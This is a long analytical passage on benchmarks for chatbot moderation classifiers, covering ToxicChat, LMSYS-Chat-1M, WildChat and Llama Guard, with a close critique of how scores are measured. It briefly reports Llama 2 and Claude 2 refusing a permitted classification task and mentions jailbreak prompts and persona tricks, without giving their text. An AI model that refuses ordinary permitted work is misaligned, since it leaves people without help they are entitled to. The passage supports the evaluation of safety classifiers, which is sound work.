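Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat at random into a training half and a test half. They first ran four existing tools on the test half: OpenAI's moderation tool, Perspective, ToxDectRoberta (a classifier trained on tweets) and HateBERT (a language model trained further on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities). They used the recommended thresholds, which meant OpenAI's own yes-or-no verdict and a score of 0.7 for Perspective. F1 and the other measures below are percentages, and jailbreak recall is the share of jailbreak prompts that the tool flagged as toxic.

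| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |
| Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

The percentages are consistent with a test half that has 366 toxic prompts, 86 of them jailbreaks. If those counts are right, Perspective flagged 11 prompts, 10 of which were toxic, and missed the other 356 toxic prompts. OpenAI's tool caught 43 of the 366. Both tools flagged very few prompts, but the ones they flagged were usually toxic.

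HateBERT failed in the opposite way, by flagging too many prompts. Its precision and recall imply about 4,500 flags, nearly nine in ten of the prompts in the test half. It flagged a larger share of harmless prompts than of toxic ones, and a tool that flagged everything would have had a slightly higher F1, about 13. This may reflect a fault in the researchers' setup as much as a difference between Reddit and chatbots. The number of flags also conflicts with the paper's statement that it scores models only on the human-labelled part of the test half, which has fewer than 3,000 prompts.

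The low recall of OpenAI's tool and Perspective depends heavily on the thresholds. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, lowered Perspective's threshold to 0.5 and used the highest of its six category scores, and its F1 rose to 23.8. LMSYS, the research group that ran the Vicuna demo, reports in its *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* (2024) that OpenAI's tool reaches an F1 of 61.4 at a threshold of 0.02. LMSYS tested a newer version of the tool, so the threshold does not account for the whole gain. LMSYS also does not explain in the card how it chose 0.02. If it picked the value that worked best on the test data, 61.4 is too high an estimate of the tool's performance.

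Both tools look better on AUPRC, which needs no threshold. Xie and colleagues measured 0.604 for OpenAI's tool and 0.487 for Perspective, against a chance score of about 0.07. Both tools rank toxic prompts well above most harmless ones, but they give nearly all prompts low scores. Lin and colleagues relied on the same property when they used Perspective as a filter. The first experiment is therefore good evidence against putting a web-comment classifier in front of a chatbot at its default settings, but much weaker evidence that such a classifier has learned nothing useful about prompts.

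### The same model trained on different sources

The second experiment is more informative because it keeps the model fixed. Lin and colleagues trained a separate version of RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model from 2019, on each of several datasets and tested every version on ToxicChat. They cut down the larger datasets so that size would not affect the comparison. Each row shows the average of five runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation of F1 in brackets.

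| Training data | Kind of text | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSTA | Tweets | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 (2.5) | 7.9 |
| MovieReview | Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 |
| Jigsaw | Web comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 (4.3) | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | Text generated by GPT-3 | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 (1.8) | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Sentences from web pages | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 (1.4) | 37.7 |
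| ConvAbuse | Messages to older chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 (8.0) | 32.3 |
| All six combined | Mixed | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 (0.9) | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts to Vicuna | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 (1.2) | 83.5 |

ConvAbuse did best of the outside sources, although its messages are mostly insults and sexual remarks to a machine, and few resemble a request for a recipe or a story. In both ConvAbuse and ToxicChat, people address a chatbot, often in the second person and sometimes about sex. ConvAbuse's lead over RealToxicityPrompts is well within the variation between runs, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance.

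The combined training set includes ConvAbuse's data, but the model trained on it scored nine points lower than the model trained on ConvAbuse alone. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but dilution is a likely cause. ConvAbuse has only about 4,200 public messages, because Cercas Curry and colleagues could not release Alana's data, while the sample of tweets alone had 8,000. Most of the combined set must therefore be text that people did not write to chatbots, labelled under other policies. The jailbreak results fit this explanation. Models trained on three of the individual sources each caught a third or more of the jailbreak prompts, but the combined model caught 5%, about as few as the model trained on Jigsaw's comments. It seems to have learned to judge the wording, which works for most of the combined data but fails on politely worded jailbreaks. A stricter threshold can't fully explain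 the drop, because it would normally have raised precision, and precision fell too. Still, ConvAbuse's scores vary so much between runs that five runs are not enough to be sure of the size of the gap.

The model trained on ToxiGen caught 80% of jailbreak prompts, but about four in five of its flags were wrong. A model that flags so freely will catch many jailbreak prompts anyway, so the 80% recall overstates how well it distinguishes them from other prompts.

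Cercas Curry and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment with ConvAbuse as the test set, and training on web comments worked far better there. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive messages, so their scores are not comparable with those above. BERT, another general-purpose language model, scored 88.9 when trained on ConvAbuse and 88.4 when trained on Wikipedia comments. The Wikipedia dataset was about 40 times larger than the others, and cutting it to a similar size lowered the score to 83.7. Training on tweets gave only 37.6. Insults to a chatbot read much like insults to a Wikipedia editor, so enough Wikipedia comments can make up for the change of source, but comment sections contain few polite requests for something harmful. Together, the two experiments suggest that the kind of harm matters at least as much as whether the message is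 addressed to a chatbot.

The model trained on ToxicChat scored 72.1 on held-out prompts from the same demo as its training data, while the other models were tested on a source and a labelling policy that were both new to them. Its score therefore should not be compared with the other rows. It shows that a modest model can fit this dataset fairly well, but does not measure how that model would do on prompts from another chatbot's users.

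The split may also overstate how well the model detects jailbreaks. People copy jailbreak prompts from each other, so both halves may contain near copies of the same prompt. This may partly explain why the model caught 83.5% of jailbreak prompts but only 68.7% of toxic prompts overall. LMSYS later trained a larger model, T5-large, on the same data and reached an F1 of 82.2. This score also comes from a held-out split, as would the ToxicChat score of any guard model trained on ToxicChat.

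Hu and colleagues estimated how much a closely matched training set helps. Their detector, MULI, uses the probability that the language model Llama 2 will begin its reply with each possible word, such as "Sorry", and learns which openings go with toxic prompts. When trained on ToxicChat, it had an AUPRC of 0.913 on the test half. They also trained it on prompts they had labelled themselves, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a much larger log from the chatbot site of the group that made ToxicChat. That version scored 0.796, even though it had about 1,500 more training examples. The service was largely the same, so the loss of 0.12 must come mainly from differences in sampling, period and labelling. The loss would probably be larger for developers who move to an unrelated service.

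### Adding the chatbot's reply

Lin and colleagues expected Vicuna's replies to help the classifier. A refusal suggests that the prompt was toxic, and if Vicuna doesn't refuse a toxic prompt, its reply may be easier to recognise as harmful. They trained RoBERTa on the prompt alone, the reply alone, and both together. F1 was 72.1 with the prompt, 63.3 with the reply and 72.6 with both. Adding the reply to the prompt therefore improved F1 by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs, and jailbreak recall fell slightly, from 83.5 to 82.8.

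The labels describe the prompt, however, so the reply is only indirect evidence. The experiment does not measure how well a classifier finds harmful replies, and a harmful reply to a harmless prompt would count as non-toxic. Hu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to inspect only prompts, but they define their task as finding prompts that may lead to harmful responses. The result does not support inspecting only prompts for that task, since nobody labelled ToxicChat's replies. Still, the score of 63.3 for replies is close to the score for prompts, which means that Vicuna's replies carried much of the information about whether the prompt was toxic.

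### One name, several test sets

Researchers now report ToxicChat scores for most new guard models, but they do not all use the same version of the dataset. It has two releases, 1123 and 0124, named after the month and year. The labels changed slightly between the paper and the later release. Hu and colleagues count 746 toxic prompts and 204 jailbreak prompts across both halves of the dataset, while the percentages in the paper work out to about 722 and 178.

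The choice of prompts makes a bigger difference. Hu and colleagues score the whole test half, including the prompts that Perspective filtered out. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *ExpGuard* (2026) use only the 2,853 test prompts with human labels. Researchers also define harmful prompts differently. Hsu and colleagues count any prompt labelled as toxic or as a jailbreak, whereas *JavelinGuard* (2025), which is about detecting attacks on chatbots, counts only jailbreaks. The last column shows a baseline, the F1 of a classifier that flags every prompt.

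| Test | Prompts | Harmful | Prevalence | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: whole test half, toxic | 5,083 | 362 | 7.1% | 13 |
| Hsu and colleagues: human-labelled part, toxic or jailbreak | 2,853 | 362 | 12.7% | 23 |
| *JavelinGuard*: both halves, jailbreak only | 10,165 | 206 | 2.0% | 4 |

Merging the toxicity and jailbreak labels seems to change little, since Hu and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both count 362 harmful prompts. Lin and colleagues introduced the jailbreak label for a special kind of toxic prompt, so nearly every jailbreak prompt should already count as toxic. Merging can matter more when a researcher judges the whole conversation. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) traced disputed labels partly to jailbreak attempts that the chatbot had refused and partly to missing replies.

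Dropping the filtered prompts can only raise a classifier's F1 or leave it unchanged. These prompts all count as harmless, so removing them can eliminate false alarms but not correct flags. For example, a classifier with 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate on every kind of prompt would go from an F1 of 71 to 76. A real classifier would probably gain less, since the filtered prompts are easy and it would seldom flag them. The gain would be large for a classifier like HateBERT, which flags nearly everything.

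Results for the same model differ even when the test is nominally the same. Xie and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.635 for Llama Guard on release 1123, and Hu and colleagues report 0.701. The instructions given to the model may contribute to the gap. Hu and colleagues kept Llama Guard's default instructions, whereas in the original tests Inan and colleagues replaced its policy with a short description of ToxicChat's. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one classifier is better than another, unless the same team tested both.

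Scores are safer to compare within one paper than across papers. Hsu and colleagues trained Breeze Guard on synthetic prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin about local scams, rumours and slurs. On ToxicChat it reached an F1 of 49 when it wrote out its reasoning first and 39 when it did not, while IBM's general-purpose Granite Guardian 3.3 reached 65. ToxicChat is a demanding test for Breeze Guard because its source, language and policy all differ from those of the training data, so the low score can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The strongest recent scores are much higher, at 83.5 and 84.5 for the two versions of the guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), but ToxicChat is still the hardest of that paper's seven benchmarks.

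### One demo, two weeks in 2023

ToxicChat contains prompts that visitors typed into one experimental chatbot within about two weeks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that data from ChatGPT or Bard, which had far more traffic, would have represented users and languages better, but they had no access to it. People who tried a new open-source chatbot in spring 2023 were probably more technical than today's users and more inclined to test its limits. The dataset's jailbreak prompts also date from that spring, so a classifier that catches the Stephen King prompt may not catch newer jailbreaks.

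The 7.1% prevalence also comes from that one demo and period. *ShareChat* (2025), which covers newer logs from several chatbots, found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detector. The similarity is hard to interpret because the *ShareChat* figures rely on machine labels and are based on whole conversations instead of first messages.

ToxicChat includes only the first message of each conversation, so it misses harmful requests that come later, such as one made after the user has set up an unrestricted persona. The three-word minimum also removes the shortest insults, which would matter if people still wrote to chatbots as tersely as they did to Alana. The test half holds only 86 jailbreak prompts, so a measured recall of 83.5% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a separate score on 89 adversarial prompts from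 ToxicChat, where a single prompt changes the score by more than a percentage point.

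## LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat: large chat logs labelled by machines

Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat by hand, which kept it to about 10,000 prompts. Two other public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, are about a hundred times larger, and their harm labels come from automatic classifiers. Researchers use both logs to study harmful chatbot use, and WildGuard and some later guard models were trained on data from them.

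### Two free chatbot sites

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the website that hosted the Vicuna demo. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors could choose among 25 models, but nearly half of the conversations are with one version of Vicuna, the site's default. The site was free and required no registration, though visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the researchers to release their conversations.

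Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT through a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In return, users agreed in two steps to let the researchers collect their transcripts. The original log has a million conversations. An update, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, has 4,743,336 and runs to the end of July 2025.

Neither site's users were representative of the public. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They also found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted, and left them in the dataset. Zhao and colleagues expect that many of their users were developers, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss topics they would avoid on a service with accounts.

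WildChat seems to contain a larger share of work-related conversations than ChatGPT as a whole. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 61% of conversations in the Australian part of WildChat as work-related, against 37% in OpenAI's worldwide figures for ChatGPT. The paper's WildChat samples from the United States, Britain, Canada and China were also above the worldwide figure, at 41% to 84%, so Australian habits can't fully explain the gap. Part of it may arise because the paper used a version of WildChat that leaves out conversations a classifier flagged as toxic. Those conversations probably include a lot of sexual role-play and little office work.

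### Newer logs from 2025 and 2026

Newer logs cover more products. *ShareChat* contains 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. In September 2026, *sharetrawl*, which builds on that collection, held 244,484 conversations from nine services, including the Chinese chatbots Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. *@GrokSet* adds 182,707 public threads in which Grok took part on the social network X.

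These people were using ordinary products, which is better than a research demo, but they chose which conversations to publish. Sharetrawl's maintainers warn that people share what is interesting, impressive, funny or outrageous. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with a crime has an obvious reason not to post the link.

Donated histories partly avoid this problem, because participants hand over everything they typed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, 55% to 64% of the conversations were personal. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States. Donors are also volunteers, and those in the first study were all paid crowd workers.

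The range of users, countries and products is therefore wider than in 2023, but the supply of harm labels from human annotators has not kept up. ShareChat and sharetrawl both rely on models to label harmful conversations.

### What OpenAI's tool flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every message and counted a conversation as unsafe if the tool flagged any message in it, from either the user or the chatbot. The tool flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. Some conversations fall into several categories, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

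| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

The tool flagged user messages in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B and in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the gap. A few heavy users or scripts could have caused it, in which case the overall rate of 5.4% also depends partly on who happened to use the site.

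Zheng and colleagues expected the true number of harmful conversations to be higher, because they had read samples and found many potentially harmful conversations that the tool had not flagged.

### A test built from one tool's misses

LMSYS-Chat-1M builds a test from some of these misses, using 110 hand-labelled toxic messages that version 005 of OpenAI's tool had not flagged. The set also includes 25 non-toxic messages, but the paper does not make clear whether these are among the 110 or additional to them. The test therefore has either 110 or 135 messages, roughly four in five of which are toxic.

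The researchers gave several language models written definitions of the five categories and asked them to classify each message. They also fine-tuned a small model, Vicuna-7B, as a moderator. Its training data included the top 1,000 messages that OpenAI's tool had flagged in each category and 1,000 normal messages, with explanations by GPT-4. For comparison, they ran version 006 of OpenAI's tool, the latest at the time. The scores are micro-F1, a single F1 computed from the total correct flags, false alarms and misses across all categories.

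| Model | Zero-shot | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned Vicuna-7B | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI's tool, version 006 | 0.36 | – |
| Original Vicuna-7B | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic's Claude 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Meta's Llama 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Llama 2 scored zero because it refused nearly every task, and Claude 2 refused some. OpenAI's tool did only a little better than a classifier that puts every message in every category, which would score about 0.3.

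The selection of messages guaranteed that version 005 of OpenAI's tool would have a recall of zero on them. It also made a poor result likely for version 006, the successor to 005, because successive versions of a classifier tend to do well or badly on the same messages.

Suppose that ordinary traffic contains 1,000 toxic messages and an old tool catches 800 of them. An update catches the same 800 plus 70 of the remaining 200. A rival also catches 800, but its mistakes are independent of the old tool's, so it catches 160 of the 200 that the old tool missed. The update has the higher recall on ordinary traffic, 87% against 80%. But on a test made only of the old tool's misses, the update's recall is 35% and the rival's is 80%. That test would rank the two classifiers in the wrong order even if all its labels were correct.

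Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this kind of effect in tests of language understanding. They removed the questions that were easy for one model and scored 18 models on the rest. Scores fell for nearly all of them, and especially far for models built from the same base as the filtering model. The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering.

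Phang and colleagues also found that human annotators disagreed disproportionately often on the questions left over. A similar problem may have arisen here. Zheng and colleagues classify one missed message as hate, but another team might have called it harmless. It is two lines of mock code that compare white and black people and print the words "racist comment".

The test also provides very little information about false alarms. It has only 25 harmless messages, so a single mistake changes the false positive rate by four percentage points. On real traffic, the difference between 1% and 2% can decide whether a tool is usable. The ranking at the top of the table is also uncertain, because the gap between GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Vicuna is small for a test of this size and reverses when both models are given one example.

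The test shows only that OpenAI's tool had blind spots, that version 006 had not removed them all, and that some other models could catch many of the missed messages. Estimating how often the tool fails on ordinary traffic would also require knowing how many unflagged messages the researchers read to find the missed ones, which they don't report.

### Two detectors on WildChat

Zhao and colleagues labelled WildChat with OpenAI's tool and Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's web comments. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. At least one tool flagged about 10.4%, so the two agreed on little more than a third of the messages that either flagged.

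Counting harmless messages raises the agreement to 93%, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.49.

Treating OpenAI's flags as the correct labels would give Detoxify a precision of 46% (3.73/8.12), a recall of 62% (3.73/6.05) and this F1:

F1 = 2 × 3.73 / (8.12 + 6.05) ≈ 0.53

Treating Detoxify's flags as correct would swap the precision and recall and give OpenAI's tool the same F1. Neither calculation shows which tool is better. Zhao and colleagues manually checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. Many of each tool's apparent false alarms were therefore toxic messages that the other had missed.

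The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many toxic messages both detectors missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they caught both times. If the detectors caught toxic messages independently and had no false alarms, 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or about 13.2%, of messages would be toxic, and nearly 3% of messages would be toxic but unflagged. Real detectors break both assumptions. They tend to miss the same subtle messages, which makes the estimate too low, and their false alarms make it too high. I would not rely on the exact figure, but the messages flagged by at least one detector clearly don't include all the toxic ones.

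The openly available version of WildChat leaves out every conversation that either detector flagged. ShareChat counts 3,199,860 conversations in this version, about a third fewer than in the full version, which researchers must apply to use. Both detectors missed every harmful message that remains, so the open version has the same selection problem as Zheng and colleagues' test. It also lacks the harmless messages that the detectors wrongly flagged. Rerunning either detector on it at the original settings would therefore produce no flags and a false positive rate of zero.

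### When a classifier supplies the labels

A classifier always scores perfectly against its own labels. If a better classifier catches a harm that the labelling tool missed, the test counts this as a false alarm. Agreement with machine labels may be useful to know, but it measures how closely a classifier matches the labelling tool rather than how accurate it is.

The same problem affects a jailbreak benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from 50 conversations in their log. They counted a jailbreak as successful if version 006 of OpenAI's tool flagged the chatbot's reply, and reported success rates of 34% for GPT-4 and 66% for a version of Vicuna. A harmful reply that the tool missed counts as a failed jailbreak, so a model could look safer by producing kinds of harm that the tool tends to miss.

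The counts leave out any harm that the tool has no category for. In sharetrawl, where Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgments, misinformation is the largest category, with 12,564 of the 14,998 flagged conversations, while sexual content accounts for 1,921. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, sexual content is the largest category, and misinformation doesn't appear because OpenAI's tool has no category for it. The two datasets also differ in their users and chatbots, but misinformation would be missing from the LMSYS-Chat-1M counts whatever people had typed.

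Even comparisons between chatbots can depend on the detector. Among the five services in ShareChat, Detoxify flagged the highest share of replies as toxic for Claude (6.4%), while OpenAI's tool put Grok first (6.3%) and Claude third (3.1%). Claude's figures are noisy because they come from only 946 conversations, but both detectors scored the same chatbots.

A language model can apply a broader policy than a fixed classifier, but it makes its own errors. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku labelled the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "you" was changed to "they". To check whether Haiku was detecting rudeness that human raters had overlooked, they looked at comments in which no rater had marked any toxicity or insult. Haiku flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more.

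This error can create a trend that isn't there. Replies deep in a thread contain the word "you" more often, so toxicity rises with depth under Haiku's labels but falls slightly under the human labels. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the false trend steeper. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with high overall agreement (a kappa of 0.9) could produce anything from a clear fall to a clear rise.

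Haiku showed no such bias overall in chatbot dialogues, so this error may matter little for chat logs. Yue and Vance could test for this bias only because people had already labelled the dialogues.

### Auditing the labels with small human samples

The main reason to use machine labels is that human labelling takes so much time. At one minute per conversation, a full-time worker would need about eight years to read LMSYS-Chat-1M once, and reliable labels need several readers per conversation. They would spend most of that time on harmless text and much of the rest on distressing text.

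Measuring a classifier's mistakes requires far fewer human labels than having people label every conversation. An auditor can draw random samples from both the flagged and the unflagged conversations. Suppose people read 500 of the 54,427 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and find that 400 are harmful, then read 2,000 unflagged ones and find 20. Scaled up to the full dataset, the tool caught about 43,500 harmful conversations and missed about 9,500, for a recall of 82%. The estimate of missed conversations rests on only 20 cases, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 88%. That range is still far more informative than a test made only of misses, and it requires reading 2,500 conversations instead of a million.

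Zhao and colleagues manually checked only messages that one detector had flagged, so their check is evidence about false alarms but not about harms that both detectors missed. Sharetrawl's maintainers sampled 2,000 conversations that their cheap first-stage model had rejected, and Claude Opus judged that one of them deserved a flag. This shows that the cheap model seldom rejects what Opus would flag, but people would have to read the sample to find harms that both models overlook.

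Yue and Vance's audit method, Threadsafe, uses the machine's scores to decide which comments people should read, and then corrects the machine's predictions with the human labels. For a simple count of harmful messages, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the correction works like this:

estimated total = machine's count + sum over the sample of (human label − machine label) / chance of selection

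A message with a 1-in-500 chance of selection represents 500 messages. If a person calls it harmful and the machine did not, the estimate rises by 500. The auditor sets the chances in advance, so the estimate matches a full human count on average, however bad the machine labels are. Poor labels only make it less precise. In simulated audits of the news comments, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

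Rare harms are still hard to find by sampling. If the tool had missed self-harm in one of every 10,000 unflagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log would contain about 95 such cases, and a random sample of 2,000 would probably include none. Sampling suspicious messages more heavily helps if some classifier scores the missed cases higher than ordinary messages.

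## Llama Guard: a generalisation claim based on benchmarks it was not trained on

Hand-labelled chatbot data is scarce, so developers rely heavily on a few public test sets to show that a new classifier generalises. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, two months after ToxicChat came out, and compared it with OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective on that dataset. None of the three had been trained on ToxicChat, and Llama Guard performed best. Inan and colleagues took this as a sign that it adapts well to new data and policies, a claim the result partly supports.

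### A policy that the operator can swap

The training prompts came from Anthropic's red-team data, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Inan and colleagues kept the first message of each conversation and had an internal version of Llama write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled 13,997 prompts and their replies as safe or unsafe and gave each a category. They marked 6,769 prompts (48%) as unsafe, of which more than half concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned self-harm. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose language model, on a random three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

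Llama Guard takes its labelling policy as part of the input. Each input contains an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. An operator with different rules can replace the list without retraining the model.

This works only if the model uses the list, so the researchers altered some training examples. In some, they removed a random selection of categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for help buying an illegal gun was labelled "safe" once the weapons category was removed. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them. These changes train the model to ignore categories that are missing from the list, but not to apply new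 definitions, because every training example used a subset of the same six categories.

### Scoring tools that follow different policies

OpenAI's tool and Perspective have fixed categories that don't match Meta's. Inan and colleagues used three ways of scoring to get round this.

For an overall harmful-or-not score, they took the highest score that a tool gave in any of its own categories:

overall score = max(score in category 1, ..., score in category *n*)

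A tool gets credit for flagging a harmful text even if it assigns the wrong category. If OpenAI's tool gives a bomb threat a high harassment score, that counts as a detection.

The Llama Guard paper scored the model on a single category by putting only that category in the input and treating everything else as negative, including texts with other kinds of harm. To do well on weapons, for example, Llama Guard had to flag requests for guns but not requests for drugs.

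The rival tools can't take such an instruction, so the researchers tested them on each category using only harmful texts from that category and benign texts. This test doesn't penalise a tool for confusing drugs with guns. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that it removes difficult cases and can make a tool look better than it is. They used it only for the rivals, so it can't explain Llama Guard's lead. On weapons prompts, OpenAI's tool had an AUPRC of 0.035 even with this advantage, against 0.798 for Llama Guard. The test set seems to contain about 35 such prompts, so random guessing would score roughly 0.02. OpenAI's tool had no weapons category, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between the two policies.

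The next table gives the overall AUPRC scores. Its bottom row shows the share of harmful texts, which is also the score expected from random guessing. The share for OpenAI's set comes from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which reports 522 harmful texts out of 1,680.

| Tool | Meta's prompts | Meta's responses | OpenAI's set | ToxicChat |
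|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's tool | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| Share harmful | 48% | 53% | 31% | about 7% |

Llama Guard scores higher than OpenAI's tool on Meta's data, but slightly lower on OpenAI's dataset, whose labels follow OpenAI's policy. ToxicChat is the closest to a neutral test, since neither company wrote its policy or labelled its prompts.

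The table has no AUPRC for GPT-4, but in the paper's appendix GPT-4 reaches an F1 of 0.816 on Meta's prompts without any moderation training, against 0.872 for Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues report no GPT-4 result on ToxicChat, so Llama Guard ranks first among only three systems there.

Llama Guard's response score may also partly reflect how it judges the prompts. Liu and colleagues asked it to judge replies that consisted of a single space. These replies were equally harmless whatever the prompt, but Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% when the prompt was safe and 29% when it was unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 250 harmless replies, in which the share that Llama Guard 3 flagged was 21 percentage points higher when the replies followed an unsafe prompt. A classifier that partly judges the prompt can still score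 well on responses if harmful prompts in the test set usually come with harmful replies.

### What rewriting the policy achieved

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's dataset with different policies in its input. It scored 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 scored by OpenAI's own tool.

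The improvement from the category names is only 0.01, too small to mean much on a test with 522 harmful texts. Adding examples helped more, but it also made the test less strict, because the prompt then included samples of the target policy. The paper does not state where the examples came from. If they came from OpenAI's set, they also gave Llama Guard samples of the kind of text in that set.

Llama Guard's high score without any adaptation is perhaps the more interesting result. Meta's and OpenAI's policies largely agree on whether a text is harmful, but much less on which category it belongs to, since Llama Guard puts violence and hate in one category and has no specific guidance on harassment or graphic violence. This is why it scored lower on OpenAI's individual categories.

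### From a new benchmark to a claim about generalisation

The argument from ToxicChat has two premises and a conclusion:

1. None of the three tools had trained on ToxicChat.
2. Llama Guard ranked ToxicChat's toxic prompts above its harmless ones better than the other two did.
3. Therefore, what Llama Guard learned from Meta's labelled data carried over to a new source.

The first premise, that none of the three tools was trained on ToxicChat, is probably true. Meta knew what data it had used for fine-tuning, and the base model, Llama 2, came out three months before ToxicChat. Inan and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the other two tools, but OpenAI and Google had little time to use a dataset released in October 2023.

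Lin and colleagues had used Perspective's low scores to set 45% of the benchmark's labels, though, so toxic prompts that Perspective missed may be labelled harmless. This favours Perspective, which makes Llama Guard's win over it slightly more convincing.

The second premise is better supported for Perspective than for OpenAI's tool, because Llama Guard led Perspective by 0.094 and OpenAI's tool by only 0.038. Inan and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't state which part of ToxicChat they used. With 360 to 720 toxic prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so a lead of 0.038 is not decisive. Xie and colleagues' later scores put the three tools in the same order. This gives some reassurance about the tools and their versions, but the scores come from the same prompts, so they can't rule out that the sample happened to favour Llama Guard.

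The inference is weaker than either premise. Llama Guard differs from its rivals in both its training data and its base model, which was much larger than theirs. Pretraining may have given Llama 2 enough information about crime, drugs and *Breaking Bad* to do well on ToxicChat with very little moderation training. Hu and colleagues' detector, which uses the likely first words of an ordinary Llama 2 model's response, relied on the same kind of information. Inan and colleagues tried the obvious control, Llama 2 without Meta's fine-tuning, but recorded its score as zero because it did not answer in the required format. That score therefore does not measure how much of this information Llama 2 had.

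Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of Meta's data. The researchers fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training half. With 20% of the data (about 1,000 prompts, some 70 of them toxic), Llama Guard did about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it (about 5,000 prompts), and it stayed ahead when both had the same amount. The base model is identical, so Meta's labelled data must have caused the difference. Part of the difference may come from plain Llama 2 also having to learn to answer "safe" or "unsafe", but learning two words should not take thousands of examples.

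This is good evidence that Meta's training helped on another source once the model had also been trained on some labelled data from that source. That differs from the claim about benchmarks the model was not trained on, because both models were then tested on held-out data from a source they had already been trained on.

The zero-shot result supports a relative ranking of the three tools on one new source. It gave a company choosing among them for an English-language chatbot in late 2023 a reason to prefer Llama Guard, but much less reason to think Llama Guard was good enough. An AUPRC of 0.626 means that precision averaged about 63% across all levels of recall, so on average more than a third of flags would be false alarms.

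The result also provides little evidence about performance on data less similar to the training set. Anthropic's red-team prompts and ToxicChat are both collections of English opening messages to chatbots. ToxicChat differed much more from the web comments on which Perspective was trained. Inan and colleagues warn that all the fine-tuning data is in English and that they can't promise adequate performance in other languages.

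### How much of the fall comes from prevalence

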